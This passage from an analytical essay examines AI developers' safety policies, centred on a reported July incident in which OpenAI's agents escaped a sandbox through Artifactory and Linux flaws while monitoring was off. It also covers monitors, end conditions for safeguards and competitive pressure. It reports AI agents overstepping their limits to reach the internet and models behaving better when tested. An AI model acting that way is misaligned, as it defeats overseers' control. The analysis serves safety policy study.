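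OpenAI has tried to do so. Its new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, which would still leave about 12 of the 13 hours. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that since November, OpenAI's rules have also called for an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The company's monitoring did catch the smaller escape in September. So the third premise was accurate for OpenAI in July and may be less accurate now, though one quick detection is little evidence about the next model.

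### Whether the safeguards were off

As expected from the argument, OpenAI's usual hacking classifiers were off during the breach, but only because the company was testing how well the models could hack. Declaring a crisis earlier would not have kept them on, because the company needed the test result to choose safeguards for the model's release.

This excuse applies to the classifiers but not to the monitoring. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Monitoring can run without blocking anything, so it needn't spoil a test. When OpenAI later tested whether Astra would cheat on hacking tasks, it ran the safeguards in an "observation-only mode."

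The isolated environment was a standing safeguard that stayed on throughout the July breach, but it had a flaw and the agents got out. The breach therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the argument's. OpenAI lacked a useful safeguard where it had judged the risk to be low, and the safeguard it relied on was weaker than it thought. An AI developer may make that mistake most often inside its own laboratory, where settings vary between experiments and customers can't see them.

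### A model keeps its abilities

A more basic problem with the analogy is that a released model keeps its abilities, so the original reason for a safeguard doesn't expire the way it does for platforms after inauguration day, when election risk recedes.

However, risk depends on how vulnerable the targets are as well as on the attacker's ability. JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, repaired the flaws OpenAI had reported after the breach. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for one version credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. An attack that relies on one of them should fail against anyone who has installed the update.

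Events between July 5 and July 8 show how little a single repair may achieve. After OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, it shut down the affected installation, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to JFrog. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same product. OpenAI had reduced the risk from the first flaw, but the agents could still find others.

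Announcing a repair can temporarily raise the risk, because attackers learn about the flaw before everyone has fixed it. On July 19, agents noticed that a machine at OpenAI was running a version of Linux with a recently disclosed flaw. They found a published attack and adapted it. A temporary safeguard would suit this situation. A developer could refuse detailed help with a newly announced flaw until most users had installed the update, which outsiders can measure.

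The risk could also fall more broadly if defenders used AI to find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. If other organizations did the same, in two years there might be few flaws left for a model that is dangerous today to exploit. But companies keep writing new software, and many small ones update slowly. Dangerous knowledge of biology is harder to defend against, because immunizing people against a new disease takes longer than updating software.

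A model can also become safer to use as its developer learns more about it. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would attack outside systems if it got stuck on a task. It runs a test that catches 90 percent of such models, never flags a safe one, and finds nothing. The chance then falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1 percent

If the test catches only half of them, perhaps because models behave better when tested, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. In both cases, the company has become less uncertain about an unchanged model, so it can reasonably relax safeguards it adopted because of that uncertainty.

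OpenAI has some evidence of this kind for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behavior set off roughly half as many warnings for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI kept the monitoring on. Astra still set off some warnings, and everyday coding is less likely to prompt misconduct than an impossible hacking task.

A new model is thus least understood just after training, which is a good reason for extra caution then. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, much longer than Anthropic's 14 days. Like Meta's scheduled block on new political ads, a waiting period starts automatically and gives staff time to run tests.

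### Competition

Developers also worry that caution will help their rivals. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet its safety requirements. PC Gamer quotes that promise and reports that it is missing from version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on February 24.

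An Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported. The research organization GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company thinks falling behind would be bad for safety, because a less careful developer would take the lead if the most careful one paused. Anthropic therefore turned some of its requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding level of protection against model theft. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

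OpenAI had adopted a more limited escape clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

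There is a sensible argument for OpenAI's clause. Suppose 80 percent of the attackers OpenAI blocks would use the rival's model instead. The safeguard then prevents only a fifth of the harm it used to, while legitimate users face as many refusals as before. The argument fails if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain, and it ignores how the rival might respond. If OpenAI only has to stay slightly safer than the least careful company, that company can lower the minimum for everyone.

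A simple game shows why a promise to pause is hard to keep without help. Two developers, A and B, each start with 10 points. A developer loses 2 points by keeping its safeguards. If only one developer relaxes its safeguards, it takes 3 points of business from the other. Each developer that relaxes its safeguards also causes 4 points of expected damage to both, through accidents and public anger. The first number in each cell is A's result.

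| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | 8, 8 | 1, 9 |
| **A relaxes** | 9, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by relaxing its safeguards, and the same is true of B. So both relax and get 2 points each, when they could have had 8 each by keeping their safeguards. If a regulator took 2 points from anyone who relaxed, each would do better by keeping its safeguards, whatever the other did. Anthropic describes this dilemma when it says that some commitments make sense only if others match them.

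OpenAI's clause could help in this game if it worked as a threat. A rival that expects OpenAI to follow its example can hope for only 2 points instead of 9. But OpenAI has to see what the rival is doing, and it can see a release but mostly not training. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

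The case against both companies is that a safety promise matters most when competitors are racing ahead, since that is when a company is most tempted to break it. A promise that lapses under competition may commit the company to little beyond what it would have done anyway. Anthropic also lost some credibility by revising its commitment, because a company that drops one commitment when it becomes hard to keep may drop another.

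Events since February don't fully support either side. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulators' help. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training in September "at a real competitive cost," by its own account, and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. Neither waited for its rivals to do the same, so some unilateral caution is evidently possible.

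Six weeks is a meaningful delay. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would erase nearly half its lead. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Anthropic would now lose about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a 12-week delay then.

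Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. That is weak evidence, because the company had been public for only 11 days and other news may have moved the price. Still, it is hard to argue that shareholders will always punish a developer for being careful. Neither delay shows what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it permanently.

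### Remedies and what they cost

A developer could keep its safeguards on by default and require a written reason to relax them. OpenAI now does something like this with its monitoring. The rule would have helped in July, when nobody had to justify leaving the monitor off. It also avoids the risk of turning safeguards on too late, which can outweigh the burden of running them on many days when nothing happens. The drawbacks are extra computation, interruptions to legitimate work, and staff time spent on exemption requests. There will be many requests, because researchers sometimes need to test a model without its safeguards, so an exemption should come with a substitute, such as a monitor that observes without blocking. The rule will not work if managers approve every request automatically.

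End conditions written in advance would make it harder for a company to declare a crisis over just because it wants to get back to work. Anthropic has published no measurable condition for ending its pretraining delay. Even a clear condition can be a bad one. OpenAI could have met the condition "we have blocked the known flaw" on July 7, and its agents escaped the next day. A better condition would have required a team of attacking agents to try to escape and fail.

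Even that condition needs a numerical threshold. If *n* independent escape attempts all fail, a company can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures, the rate could still be 0.1 percent, which would mean 100 escapes a week in a laboratory that ran 100,000 comparable tasks a week. Strict conditions also cause delays, including to safety research that needs the same models. Staff may also start training models to pass the test. And a condition written for today's model may be too weak for its successor, so the company will need a way to change it, which brings back some of the discretion that the condition was supposed to remove.

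Publishing the dates on which safeguards start and stop would be easier. OpenAI's report on the breach is useful largely because it gives so many dates, which let readers work out the time between events. Researchers who studied Facebook's 63 measures had to reconstruct a partial timeline from leaks. But publishing dates can show attackers when a defense is down and reveal a company's training schedule to its rivals. A developer could avoid most of this by publishing each date a few months late, but then nobody could use the dates to object to a rollback before it happens.

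Outside reviewers can check whether a company's account is true. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on the July breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. But their review covered only June 26 to July 13, so the public has only the company's account of the first warnings in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognize its own agents' work.

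Amodei wants the law to require more, including evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" and testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Authorities could block releases they considered too dangerous. Unlike a voluntary review, that would take the final decision away from the people who bear the burden of a safeguard. These requirements would also slow releases, expose trade secrets to more people, and require experts who are already scarce. METR staff took part in the OpenAI investigation, and METR also reviewed Anthropic, so a few people may end up checking most of the industry. Critics of Amodei's earlier proposals worried that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies too much influence over the standards. A new company might struggle to afford a long review that Anthropic could easily pay for.

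Finally, a developer can apply stricter limits only to higher-risk users, as OpenAI does with Astra. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers, and the developer's software identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. About 10,000 legitimate users face the stricter limits, compared with nearly a million if the limits applied to everyone. But ten attackers keep the ordinary version, and some of those caught may open new accounts. The developer also has to monitor people more closely, since OpenAI looks at a wider range of activity when it considers a user high-risk. Security professionals are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because their ordinary work resembles an attack. Limiting high-risk users would also not have helped in July, when the agents were working for OpenAI itself.
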